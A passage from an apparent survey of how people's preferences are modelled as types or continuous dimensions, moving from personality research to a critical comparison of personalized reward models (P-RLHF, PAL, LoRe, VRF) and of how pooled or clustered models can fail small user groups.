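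They first fitted a mixture of bell-shaped clusters in this five-dimensional space. The best fit had more than a dozen clusters, many of which could simply have been the software's way of describing an irregular cloud. To find out which ones were meaningful, the researchers shuffled the scores on each trait between people. Shuffling keeps the distribution of every trait but destroys any connection between the traits. They then compared the number of people near each cluster centre in the real data with the number in the shuffled data, and kept only the centres where real people were clearly more common than chance would produce. Four remained:

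- The "average" type is relatively high in neuroticism and extraversion and low in openness.
- The "reserved" type is emotionally stable and low in openness, and not especially extraverted.
- The "role model" type is low in neuroticism and high in the other four traits.
- The "self-centred" type is high in extraversion and below average in openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

These types are regions where people are unusually common, whereas archetypes are at the edge of the population, where people are often rare. The "average" type would be an odd result for a method that looks for extremes.

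The shuffling test shows that certain combinations of traits occur more often than they would if the traits were independent, but not that there are gaps between those combinations. A distribution with four low peaks passes the test even if most people fall away from the peaks, so the result is compatible with Haslam and colleagues' finding that personality is dimensional.

Freudenstein, Strauch and colleagues objected in *Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019), and Gerlach and colleagues defended their findings in a published reply. The objection that the types aren't exhaustive is strong if we want to assign everyone to one, because the test looks for common combinations of traits and many people don't have them. The use of four datasets with different questionnaires supports the claim that the types are robust, but all four came from internet volunteers, so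 they could share the same biases.

### Types and dimensions in shopping data

Market researchers judge a description more practically, by whether it predicts what people buy. Andrews, Ainslie and Currim (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of Logit Choice Models with Discrete versus Continuous Representations of Heterogeneity*, simulated households' supermarket purchases and fitted both kinds of model, one that assigned households to a few segments and one that gave their tastes a continuous distribution.

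The continuous models fitted the recorded purchases better. But the two kinds of model were about equally good at recovering each household's tastes and predicting new purchases, except that the continuous models did very poorly when there were few purchases per household. This is surprising, because shrinkage should help most when data are scarce. Segments also pool information across households, and a household needs only enough purchases to indicate its segment. A related study by Andrews, Ansari and Currim used consumers' ratings instead of purchases, and also found that the continuous models fitted better but didn't predict better.

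*A latent class model for discrete choice analysis* (2003), by William Greene and David Hensher, compares the two approaches using New Zealand drivers' choices between kinds of road. Greene and Hensher point out that a latent class model doesn't require the analyst to assume a shape for the distribution of tastes, whereas a mixed logit does. A few classes can therefore usefully approximate a continuous distribution of unknown shape, even if drivers don't really fall into three types. When the goal is prediction, an analyst can choose between types and dimensions for convenience.

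### One vote from each person

Pairwise choices contain less information than ratings, especially when a dataset doesn't record who made them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations in which two answers would each win half the votes. Everyone could be choosing erratically, half could firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or everyone could be indifferent but required to choose. They prove that no test based only on such votes can reliably tell these populations apart, however many votes it uses.

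Saravanan and colleagues propose two additions to the survey. If people can reply that they have no preference, we can measure indifference directly. Asking the same people the same question twice separates erratic choices from stable disagreement, because

(how often two people disagree) − (how often one person disagrees with themselves)

is half the variance between people's average answers, with the two choices coded as 1 and −1.

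In the running example, answer A beats answer B by 58% to 42%. Two people picked at random from P, Q and R would disagree 49% of the time, and a person asked twice would change their answer 37% of the time. If the same 58% came from a hundred identical people, both figures would be 49%. Asking each person the same question twice therefore reveals the opposition between P and Q that the pooled model hides. This assumes that people answer afresh each time, and someone who remembers their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

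Asking each person the same question twice shows how much people differ, but not whether they form types, because a mix of two types can have the same variance as a bell curve. In principle, three answers per person also show the skewness of the differences between people, and four show the kurtosis, neither of which the correlations capture.

Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, treats erratic choices differently. Her method looks for a small number of preferences that leaves few choices unexplained, so it includes an additional preference only if doing so removes enough inconsistencies. She shows that this can recover the number of preferences behind the data, but the method assumes that there are only a few.

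Anonymous votes also don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose 32% of people value A four points above B and the other 68% value B one point above A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the vote is about 50:50, although A's average score is 0.6 points higher. The vote would be the same if everyone were indifferent, but the average difference would be zero. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, in general, nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences.

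### Why a third answer helps

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that the solution is to offer three answers instead of two. They start from a population in which half the people have tastes β and the other half have the opposite tastes, −β. If the first half choose an answer with probability p, the second half choose it with probability 1 − p, so every pair of answers splits the vote evenly. This is true for any β, so pairwise votes can't reveal its value.

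Now suppose each person sees a blunt, a moderate and a gentle answer and picks the best one. Half the people score them 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. Votes between any two answers still split 50:50. But when the Bradley–Terry formula is extended to three options, the blunt and gentle answers get 44% of the choices each, and the moderate one gets 12%. If everyone were indifferent, each would get a third. The moderate answer does badly because it's nearly everyone's second choice, which the pairwise votes don't show.

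Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem that Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. It states that one choice among three or more options from each of infinitely many people can determine the entire distribution of tastes, and therefore whether tastes form types or a continuum. There are several conditions:

- A person's score for an answer must be a weighted sum of known features, and the choice formula must be correct.
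- The answers' features must vary freely around zero.
- The answers people see must be unrelated to their tastes.
- The distribution of tastes must not have extremely heavy tails.

The theorem describes the population and doesn't identify any person's type. Enough pairwise choices from one person can identify that person's type, but the number required grows with the number of features.

The researchers tested the idea on three kinds of simulated user, two of them exact opposites. Each user made a single choice between phrases that described a personality. The table shows how often the trained models picked the phrase that each kind of user would prefer.

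| Kind of user | Share | One model for all | Types from two-way choices | Types from three-way choices | True types known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 53.2% | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Opposite of first | 30% | 51.2% | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third | 40% | 66.6% | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but the results were far below those of models given the true types. The third group did slightly worse. A choice among three options contains more information than a choice between two, which could explain part of the gain. For each kind of user, the researchers counted only the best of the trained models, which favors methods that train several models over those that train one.

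### When pairs are enough

Pairwise votes can reveal more than the case of exact opposites suggests. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that, with two types and at least five answers, the shares of votes for all pairs determine both types' scores and sizes for almost every possible population. Counting makes this plausible. Five answers form ten pairs, and there are nine unknowns: four scores for each type, after fixing one score at zero, and the size of one type. Four answers would form only six pairs, with seven unknowns.

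Equal groups with opposite tastes are one of the rare exceptions. Populations close to an exception are also difficult in practice. If the opposed groups make up 51% and 49% of the population, no pair can split more unevenly than 51:49, and it would take about 10,000 votes on a single pair to tell even that split from an equal one. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and votes on every pair from the same set of answers, whereas chatbot datasets usually contain only a few answers to each question.

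Other exceptions occur with rankings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example with answers A, B, C and D. In one population, half the people rank them ABCD and half rank them BADC. In another, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. Everyone puts A and B above C and D, and each population is evenly divided about A versus B and about C versus D. The populations differ only in which of these opinions go together. Rankings of three answers can't tell the populations apart, because they can't include both disagreements. Rankings of all four can, and so can votes on those two pairs if we know that the same person cast both.

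For larger numbers of types, Li and colleagues adapt a result from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016). The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to full rankings. If there are k types and people rank 2k − 1 answers or fewer, some populations that differ still produce identical rankings. With three types, rankings of five answers may not be enough to tell two populations apart. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves a similar result for partial rankings. Even with two types, complete data on every pair and every ranking of three answers cannot separate some populations, however many answers there are in total.

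These results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who allow rare exceptions, or Chidambaram and colleagues, who assume that an answer's features determine its score. Under that assumption, choices among one set of answers provide information about another set.

### Tests on AI preference data

Li and colleagues trained a small language model to sort simulated rankings by type. The model did no better than random guessing on rankings of only two items when there were three or four types, but it could recover the types from longer rankings.

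MoPLEx lengthens short rankings by generating extra answers with a language model and placing them below the ones people ranked. On UltraFeedback and PERSONA, it improved sorting accuracy by 43.7% on average over methods that used a single ranking model or pairwise types. But people did not rank the extra answers, and the method assumes they belong at the bottom. In a check using models trained on UltraFeedback's criteria, about 81% of the generated answers scored below the existing ones. The "types" in UltraFeedback are also criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so they were separate by construction.

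Chidambaram and colleagues ran a second test on simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 questions. Models for hidden types predicted choices better than a single model for Britain and Pakistan, and slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico. The simulation drew each user's answers from the distribution of opinion poll results in their country, so this test couldn't show whether real people within a country form types. Chidambaram and colleagues think preferences are most likely continuous, and defend types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret.

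Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. The two models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three figures are close to guessing, and the differences are too small to be convincing evidence of two types. The similarities between workers also seemed to depend on how many numbers the researchers used to describe each one. The highest correlation they reported between workers was 0.80 with eight numbers, but only 0.45 with sixteen for the same group. They didn't fit a continuous model, so even a large improvement would have shown only that the workers differed, not that they came in two types.

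## Reward models compared on the same data

Data rarely show whether people differ by type or by degree, but developers can still compare how well each description predicts people's choices. Researchers have tested three systems built for chatbot training, P-RLHF, PAL and LoRe, on some of the same datasets. P-RLHF describes each user either as a departure from a common profile or as a weighted combination of cluster centres, while PAL and LoRe describe each user as a blend. The results conflict, mostly for reasons that have little to do with how the systems describe users.

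### Two kinds of user profile in P-RLHF

A language model converts every word fragment into a list of numbers before processing it. P-RLHF, by Li and colleagues, gives each user their own lists, usually ten, and inserts them before the question, where they act like invented words that describe the user. Training adjusts these lists together with the language model. If users have described themselves in writing, that text also goes before the question.

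P-RLHF offers two formulas for the profile e_i of user i:

- Offset: e_i = e_0 + o_i
- Clusters: e_i = Σ_k w_ik v_k

In the offset version, e_0 is a generic profile and o_i is how the user differs from it. In the cluster version, v_k is a cluster centre and the weights w_ik can take any value, so the model is continuous-latent despite its name. With ten clusters, each user needs only ten weights instead of ten long lists of numbers.

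The offset version has the form of a typical-person model, but its training objective doesn't penalize o_i, so it doesn't deliberately shrink the offsets. P-RLHF learns the generic profile, e_0, by training on every recorded choice twice, once with the user's own profile and once with e_0. When Li and colleagues left out the second use, accuracy for new users fluctuated wildly during training.

### Blends in PAL and LoRe

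Chen and colleagues offer two versions of PAL. In PAL-A, a user has one favourite point, which is a blend of K prototypes, and an answer's score falls with its distance from that point. PAL-B lets the favourite depend on the question, since someone may want a short answer about cooking and a detailed one about medicine. Each prototype is then a small neural network g_k that turns a question into a direction, and the user's reward is

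r_i(question, answer) = f(answer) · Σ_k w_ik g_k(question),

where f is a learned representation of the answer. The weights are non-negative and sum to one in both versions.

LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, blends the rewards themselves:

r_i(question, answer) = Σ_k w_ik R_k(question, answer).

Moving f(answer) inside the sum in PAL-B's formula makes each term a basis reward R_k, so PAL-B is a special case of LoRe's formula, as Bose and colleagues point out. Their own basis rewards are simpler. Each R_k is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes from the question and answer. Ten basis rewards therefore require 40,960 trained numbers, plus ten weights per user. In training, LoRe averages each user's errors before adding them up across users, so someone with hundreds of comparisons doesn't count more than someone with four.

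Blending rewards can have the same effect as blending favourite answers. If the score of answer x under each basis reward is minus its squared distance to a favourite a_k, then

Σ_k w_k ‖x − a_k‖² = ‖x − Σ_k w_k a_k‖² + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect any choice. In the running example, someone who is half P and half Q prefers an answer at (5, 2) either way. But suppose one basis reward rises steadily with an answer's length and the other falls at the same rate. The two cancel out for a user who is half of each, so that user doesn't care about length, rather than wanting answers of medium length.

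PAL and LoRe do not require their components to be extreme. Unlike archetypal analysis, they also do not require each component to be a blend of real people, so a prototype may lie far outside the population. Results for PAL and LoRe are therefore evidence about shared prototypes, not extreme types.

Chen and colleagues prove that sharing prototypes reduces the number of answers needed from each person. Without them, that number grows with D, the number of coordinates used to represent an answer, which is often in the thousands. With them, it grows with K, provided that there are enough training users to learn the shared parts. For a newcomer who gives m answers to a model trained on N users, the extra error is at most of the order of

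√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m).

More answers from the newcomer reduce only the second term. The proof of this bound uses the blend constraint only to keep the sum of a person's squared weights at or below one. The proof would also work for negative weights within that limit, so the theorem supports using few components rather than requiring blends. The bound also measures error relative to the best possible model with K prototypes, which may itself fit some people badly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL can't generalize to newcomers outside the convex hull of its prototypes.

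### Offsets and clusters on PRISM

Li and colleagues compared their two user models on PRISM, whose participants rated several chatbots' answers at each turn of a conversation and picked the best to continue with. They trained versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, then had GPT-4o judge the results while playing each participant. The baseline was ordinary DPO, which was also given the participants' written descriptions. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged P-RLHF's answer at least as good as the alternative, in 76 comparisons for 20 participants.

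| User model | Against ordinary DPO | Against the answer the participant had chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 49 of 76 | 46 of 76 |
| 10 clusters | 47 of 76 | 47 of 76 |
| 100 clusters | 50 of 76 | 46 of 76 |

Li and colleagues conclude that clusters work best on PRISM, but 100 clusters beat the offset by just one comparison out of 76. Ten of the 20 participants were new to the model, so it used the generic profile for them instead of a personal one. The scores are also slightly inflated because ties count as wins for both sides, so two equally good models would each win more than half the time.

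Scores also depend heavily on the choice of participants. A version with ten clusters and no written descriptions scored 51% against ordinary DPO on the same 20 participants, but 65% on a sample of 70. Differences of two or three points between user models are not meaningful with so few participants.

### Simulated preferences for length

A larger comparison uses TL;DR, a dataset in which paid workers compared two summaries of a Reddit post. For the test on summary length mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues replaced the ten most active workers' judgments so that seven workers always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. Chen and colleagues later trained PAL on the same data. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

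| Model | Seen users | Unseen users | Answers used from each unseen user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9 | 55.4 | 0 |
| P-RLHF, offset | 91.0 | 55.3 | 0 |
| P-RLHF, 5 clusters | 91.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| PAL-A, 2 prototypes | 90.0 | 73.4 | 10 |
| PAL-B, 2 prototypes | 92.8 | 91.6 | 10 |

PAL-B's 36-point lead over P-RLHF on unseen users, which Chen and colleagues present as a major advantage, is from an unequal comparison. PAL had ten answers from each new user, and P-RLHF had none. In this simulation, one answer is enough to tell whether someone wants long or short summaries. A model with no information about a new user can at best predict the longer summary every time. In Li and colleagues' test set, 64% of the comparisons by unseen workers came from people who preferred long summaries, so no such model could have scored above 64%.

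The test users differed too. Chen and colleagues selected 31 other workers and assigned preferences to them afresh, but copied P-RLHF's scores from the original paper. A fair comparison of the descriptions would give P-RLHF the same ten answers and fit a new offset or a new set of cluster weights. With five clusters, it would have to estimate five weights, hardly more than the two numbers PAL estimates.

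On seen users, all the personalized models in the table score within three points of one another. Design details make a larger difference. PAL-A and PAL-B use the same kind of blend, but PAL-B scores 18 points higher on unseen users. A smaller version of PAL-A, which leaves the underlying language model unchanged, scores 53% on seen users with one language model and 73% with another.

The number of components doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy either. P-RLHF with two clusters predicted only 73% of choices correctly, and 51% for the workers who preferred short summaries. Two cluster centres are enough to represent two opposite tastes, so the training procedure must have failed to find a solution that the model allows, whereas PAL-B found one with two prototypes.

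Removing the generic profile from P-RLHF's offset version, so that e_i = o_i, lowered accuracy on seen users only slightly, from 91.0% to 88.9%. Shrinkage theory predicts a small drop here because the workers provided over 2,000 comparisons each on average, and a common starting point adds little to that much personal data.

### Annotators who gave their own judgments

These gains depend on disagreement that the researchers created. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues also trained PAL-A on TL;DR workers' own judgments. It correctly predicted 59.3% of choices by users seen in training with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. With one prototype, PAL treats everyone alike, so modelling individual differences barely improved its accuracy. P-RLHF's offset version scored 61.7% on the same data, but it used a 6-billion-parameter language model, while PAL trained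 only a small network on fixed sentence representations.

One explanation is that the dataset contains little disagreement. The researchers who collected it gave the workers detailed instructions and kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough. This version of PAL may also have been too weak to detect real differences. In the later test on simulated length preferences, the small PAL-A model scored only 53% with one of its language models, even though the two groups of users disagreed about every pair.

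Chen and colleagues found little disagreement in Pick-a-Pic as well. In the training set, more than one user judged 12,487 pairs of images, and users disagreed on 701 of these, or about 6%. They disagreed on none of the 1,261 such pairs in the validation set or the 1,453 in the test set. At the training set's rate, we would expect about 80 disagreements in the test set, so the dataset's creators probably selected its pairs differently.

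Chen and colleagues used a single prototype for all users on Pick-a-Pic. Their model predicted 70.5% of choices correctly, against 68.0% for PickScore, on the part of the test set that didn't overlap with PickScore's training data. Because the model had only one prototype, this improvement doesn't show whether blending prototypes helps.

Pick-a-Pic users may still have different tastes. Most pairs have only one judge, so they can't show direct disagreement. Bai and colleagues' personal weights also clearly improved predictions for active users. PAL predicts well when users' tastes differ greatly. Chen and colleagues tinted some of the images and simulated one group of users who liked red tints and another who liked blue. In the version with the most tinted images, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a pooled model.

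### LoRe on three datasets

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe against PAL on TL;DR, PRISM and PersonalLLM. PersonalLLM contains about 10,000 questions, each with answers from eight language models and scores for those answers from ten reward models. Each simulated user has its own blend of the ten scores and prefers the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

The users' blend weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random non-negative weights that sum to one. A single setting, α, controls how concentrated the weights are. At α = 1, every blend is equally likely. Higher values tend to produce even blends, and lower values tend to produce users who resemble one reward model. Bose and colleagues used 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and called the last "near uniform".

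That label is misleading. The share of users with over 90% of their weight on one reward model is 98% at α = 0.001, 82% at 0.01 and 14% at 0.1. Even at 0.1, about three quarters of users have more than half of their weight on one reward model. PersonalLLM with these settings therefore mainly tests methods on users who are close to pure types, and it doesn't measure how well a method handles users who are evenly mixed.

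Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly, first for seen users and then for unseen users. VPL is the method that infers a user's position with a neural network.

| Data | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | 86.3 / 86.4 | 86.4 / 86.5 | 85.0 / 86.5 | 94.3 / 93.3 |
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.01 | 87.8 / 87.2 | 93.9 / 84.1 | 86.1 / 87.1 | 94.6 / 93.6 |
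| PersonalLLM, α = 0.1 | 93.2 / 93.1 | 92.0 / 92.8 | 91.7 / 91.8 | 96.0 / 96.1 |
| TL;DR, 100 answers per seen user | 60.0 / 60.0 | 63.6 / 62.1 | 64.1 / 64.9 | 65.0 / 66.2 |
| TL;DR, 150 answers per seen user | 63.2 / 64.3 | 63.4 / 62.7 | 64.4 / 63.8 | 66.2 / 66.7 |
| PRISM | 64.0 / 61.0 | 64.6 / 58.2 | 70.8 / 59.0 | 71.0 / 71.0 |

On each dataset, every method that adapts to new users had the same amount of data to adapt with: nine answers per person on PersonalLLM, 50 on TL;DR and about four on PRISM. The test is therefore fairer than the one on simulated length preferences. The pooled model does well on PersonalLLM because the ten reward models often agree on which of eight answers is best and which is worst.

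LoRe's lead over PAL can't come from the blend constraint, because both use it. On PRISM, the two methods are level on seen users, but PAL is 12 points behind on unseen ones, so LoRe's lead seems to come from PAL's difficulty in fitting weights for new users. Bose and colleagues also report that the profiles PAL inferred hardly changed as new users gave more answers. They ran PAL with the settings from its original code, which Chen and colleagues had chosen for other data. The parameter count they list for PAL matches PAL-A, the version that did much worse with new users in Chen and colleagues' own test.

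Comparing LoRe with the pooled model is more informative about personalization. Both compute weighted sums of the same 4,096 numbers, and if LoRe gave everyone the same weights, it could represent exactly the same rewards as the pooled model. If the two were equally well trained, LoRe's ten-point lead on unseen PRISM users would have to come from personal weights, a surprisingly large gain from about four answers per person.

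### A second test of the same methods

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), which introduced VRF, repeated these comparisons. All methods used Qwen3, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The researchers retrained the whole language model instead of adding a layer to a fixed one.

VRF represents each user and each basis reward as a bell curve on a shared map. The centre of a user's curve represents their tastes, and its width represents how uncertain the estimate is. VRF calculates blend weights from the distances between the user's curve and those of the basis rewards, giving closer basis rewards more weight. An encoder produces a new user's curve directly from their answers in under a millisecond, whereas fitting weights with PAL or LoRe takes about a tenth of a second.

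The cells again give accuracy for seen users, then for unseen users.

| Data | Pooled | PAL | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | 90.3 / 90.5 | 88.8 / 89.3 | 89.4 / 88.6 | 95.6 / 95.1 |
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.01 | 91.1 / 91.0 | 89.3 / 89.2 | 89.6 / 88.7 | 95.5 / 94.7 |
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.1 | 94.8 / 94.6 | 93.0 / 92.8 | 92.7 / 92.5 | 96.8 / 96.4 |
| TL;DR, 150 answers per seen user | 61.5 / 60.4 | 61.7 / 60.6 | 62.3 / 61.0 | 63.3 / 62.4 |
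| PRISM | 60.0 / 60.2 | 60.8 / 60.8 | 60.4 / 59.7 | 62.1 / 61.6 |

LoRe no longer leads in the retest. It is about level with PAL on every dataset, and on PersonalLLM both are behind the pooled model. On PRISM, LoRe's accuracy for unseen users is 11 points lower than in its developers' own test. The earlier result may still be right, because in that test LoRe started with a reward model that already captured a good deal about answer quality. Before any further training, that model predicted about 78% of choices on PersonalLLM, compared with 59% for Qwen3. But LoRe's formula is the same in both tests, so it can't explain the earlier lead on its own.

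PAL, LoRe and VRF each performed best in the paper that introduced it. Developers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals and test it with a language model that suits it. VRF's lead of one or two points on real people's choices may therefore shrink when someone else repeats the test, as LoRe's did.

### One question from each user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that people had asked online, each with a list of points that mattered to the person asking. For each question, the AI model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that deliberately avoided them. A reward model passes if it gives the first answer a higher score.

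Human raters checked all 2,830 pairs. On a five-point scale, the preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for covering the asker's points, and the rejected ones about 1.5. Both kinds of answer scored well on general quality, but preferred answers averaged 4.9 to 5.0 for helpfulness and rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6, so a model could often pick the right answer without any information about the person.

The table shows accuracy on the three topics. The personalized models and the pooled model all started from the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama.

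| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| VPL | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| PAL | 48.8 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no user profile | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |

PAL does no better than guessing, but this is weak evidence against blends. PAL learns a person's weights from several of their choices, and this dataset has only one question per person, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt the method. The lack of personal data can't fully explain the result, because even without modeling differences between users, PAL should have done about as well as the pooled model. Its lower score suggests that training failed or that the adaptation didn't suit PAL.

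The benchmark also can't show whether a model preserves disagreement between people. Each pair has one asker and one correct answer, so no two people have opposite preferences about the same pair. The benchmark tests whether a model can recognise what one person needs, and a capable general model such as Gemini does this well without any description of how people differ.

### Where the description makes a difference

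An experiment can isolate the effect of the rule for describing people only if it changes that rule and keeps the language model, the training data and the newcomers' answers the same. A few of the results come close to this.

P-RLHF's offset and cluster versions differ only in their user model. On simulated length preferences, the offset version scored 91.0% and the cluster version 91.1% for users seen in training. In a repeat with 40 workers, the offset version was slightly ahead, at 93.0% to 91.7%. With hundreds or thousands of answers per person, it made little difference whether the model described people as departures from a common profile or as points on continuous dimensions.

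The retest with Qwen3 includes PReF, whose personal weights can be negative and need not sum to one. On PersonalLLM at α = 0.001, PReF was more accurate than LoRe for seen users (94.4% to 89.4%) but less accurate for unseen ones (81.1% to 88.6%). At α = 0.1 the pattern was the same but weaker. This would be expected if blend weights protect against overfitting. On that explanation, a seen user's 45 answers were enough to estimate unrestricted weights, but an unseen user's nine were not, and the blend constraint limited the error in LoRe's estimates. However, PReF and LoRe also differ in how they are initialized and trained. The paper's general formula also gives both methods blend weights, although the researchers say they tuned each method according to its original protocol. The result is suggestive, and training LoRe with and without the constraint would test it.

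VRF's developers removed parts of their method one at a time, and their results are the most direct evidence on whether to pull users towards one centre or several. The full method pulls each user's bell curve towards the nearest of several centres, one for each basis reward. The table shows how changing this affected accuracy, averaged over seen and unseen users.

| Version of VRF | PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | TL;DR | PRISM |
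|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards several centres | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Pull towards one centre | 91.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 |
| No pull | 93.3 | 60.8 | 60.8 |

Several centres gave the best results on all three datasets. On PersonalLLM, a single centre did worse than no pull, because nearly every user there is close to one of ten pure types and few resemble the average user. The advantage of several centres was smaller on TL;DR and PRISM, which record the choices of real people. The test is somewhat unfair to the typical-person model. VRF derives its weights from distances to the basis rewards, so pulling everyone towards one point gives them all similar weights. A model built around a typical person could still learn how each user differs from that person.

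VRF also treats mixed weights differently from either sense of "mixture". Suppose a user has equal weights on two basis rewards, one that scores answer A four points above B and one that scores them equally. Blending the rewards gives A a two-point lead and an 88% chance of being preferred. If the user belonged entirely to one of two types but we didn't know which, we would average 98% and 50% to get 74%. VRF divides the blended lead by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² measures how much the basis rewards disagree. Here s² is 4, which reduces the lead to about 1.25 and the chance to 78%.

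VRF therefore has the formula of a blend, but its predictions for people with mixed weights are closer to those for people of unknown type. Training with the ordinary formula instead lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on PersonalLLM, 1.8 on TL;DR and 3.6 on PRISM. This may be because many users have mixed weights only because the model hasn't yet learned their tastes, or because a more cautious formula is better for training on noisy choices.

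VRF is the only one of these blend models with a term that pushes its components apart. Removing that term lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on both PersonalLLM and PRISM, so distinct components seem to help. But components can be far apart without being at the edge of the population. None of these experiments requires the components to be blends of real users, as archetypal analysis does, so they don't test whether extreme types would predict people's choices better or worse than ordinary prototypes.

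## How small groups are kept or lost

Researchers usually compare reward models by average accuracy, and a model can do well on that measure while failing a group that makes up 5% or 10% of the population. The most obvious cause is pooling everyone's answers. But a personalized model can also fail a small group, for example if it has too few types or if its developers stop training before it has learned the preferences of unusual users.

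### The majority's share of the vote

As Li and colleagues prove, a pooled model reproduces the vote on every pair in its training data. Suppose 70% of users like long summaries and pick the longer of two 90% of the time, while the other 30% pick it only 20% of the time. The pooled model then predicts that everyone picks the longer summary with probability

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

Their second lemma concerns how wrong this prediction is for each group. If π is the majority's share of the population, p_maj and p_min are the two groups' true probabilities, and p is the pooled one, then

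- |p − p_maj| = (1 − π) × |p_maj − p_min|
- |p − p_min| = π × |p_maj − p_min|

Each group's error is proportional to the size of the other group. Here the prediction is off by 21 percentage points for the majority and 49 for the minority. If the majority grows to 90%, its error falls to 7 points and the minority's rises to 63.

A system that always gives the higher-scoring answer makes the problem worse, because everyone gets a long summary even though the predicted preference for one is 69%.

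In Li and colleagues' simulation of length preferences, the pooled model predicted 74.8% of choices by the seven workers who preferred long summaries and 25.1% by the three who preferred short ones. The two figures add up to about 100% because the groups disagree about every pair, so a prediction that is right for one group is wrong for the other. Random guessing would have been about twice as accurate for the minority. P-RLHF, with a personal offset for each worker, predicted 89.3% of the majority's choices and 94.4% of the minority's.

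The lemma about errors covers only two groups. With three, the pooled figure isn't always least accurate for the smallest group. A small group's error is largest on questions where its preferences differ from everyone else's. In the running example, people choose answer A, at (4, 2), over answer B, at (6, 2), 58% of the time. This is off by 19 percentage points for P and 35 for Q, but only 8 for R, whose members have no preference between the two. When two answers are equally direct but have caution values of 4 and 6, members of R pick the more cautious one 77% of the time and everyone else picks it 23% of the time. The pooled figure is 29%, which is off by 48 points for R and 5 for everyone else.

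### Too few types or clusters

A model with several types can still lose R if it doesn't have enough of them. With two clusters, k-means gives P its own centre and merges Q and R at (7.25, 3.5). Archetypal analysis with two types puts the types at about (2.1, 2.2) and (7.5, 3.0), and describes each member of R as a blend of 31% of the first and 69% of the second. That blend has a caution of 2.8, but members of R want 8. The table shows how far each group is from its description.

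| Method | P | Q | R | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, two clusters | 0 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 338 |
| Archetypal analysis, two types | 0.2 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 323 |
| Either method with three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So two extreme types preserve R no better than two clusters do. R makes up 10% of the population but accounts for 75% of the remaining squared error with k-means and 87% with archetypal analysis. An analyst would see this only by checking the error for each person. By the usual measure, both methods remove more than two thirds of the squared error that a single average leaves, and with noisy survey answers an analyst could reasonably stop there.

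Whether R gets its own centre also depends on its size. Two-cluster k-means would give it one only if R had at least 35 members, which is more than Q has. With fewer members, merging R with one of its neighbours gives a smaller total squared distance to the centres.

Adding a third cluster doesn't always separate R from Q either. Suppose half of P also want answers 2.5 points more formal than people outside P do, and the other half want them 2.5 points less formal. Splitting P now reduces the error by 60 × 2.5² = 375, while separating Q from R reduces it by only 338. The third cluster therefore splits P, the largest group, over a modest difference, and R stays merged with Q.

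### A group that no type represents

A model with three archetypes keeps R because R is at the edge of the population, but no archetype represents the five people at (4, 3), inside the triangle. Even if there were fifty of them, a third of the population, the three archetypes would still be P, Q and R. Checking each person's error reveals R when there are too few archetypes, but it doesn't reveal the group at (4, 3) because the error there is zero.

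Developers cause harm when they treat the list of types as a list of the groups they need to serve. A company that builds one assistant for each type would give these people P's assistant, the nearest of the three, which is more than two points away from what they want. To check how well a system serves them, a developer first has to find them, which clustering can do.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses clustering in this way. Its reward model is a language model that uses three of a user's past choices to write a description of the user and a list of weighted criteria, such as 30 for helpfulness and 20 for factual accuracy. It then scores new answers by these criteria. The researchers converted the descriptions into lists of numbers, grouped them with k-means and refined the cluster centres into 50 prototypes. The descriptions depend on the topic, so the same person can belong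 to one prototype when asking about music and another when asking about morality.

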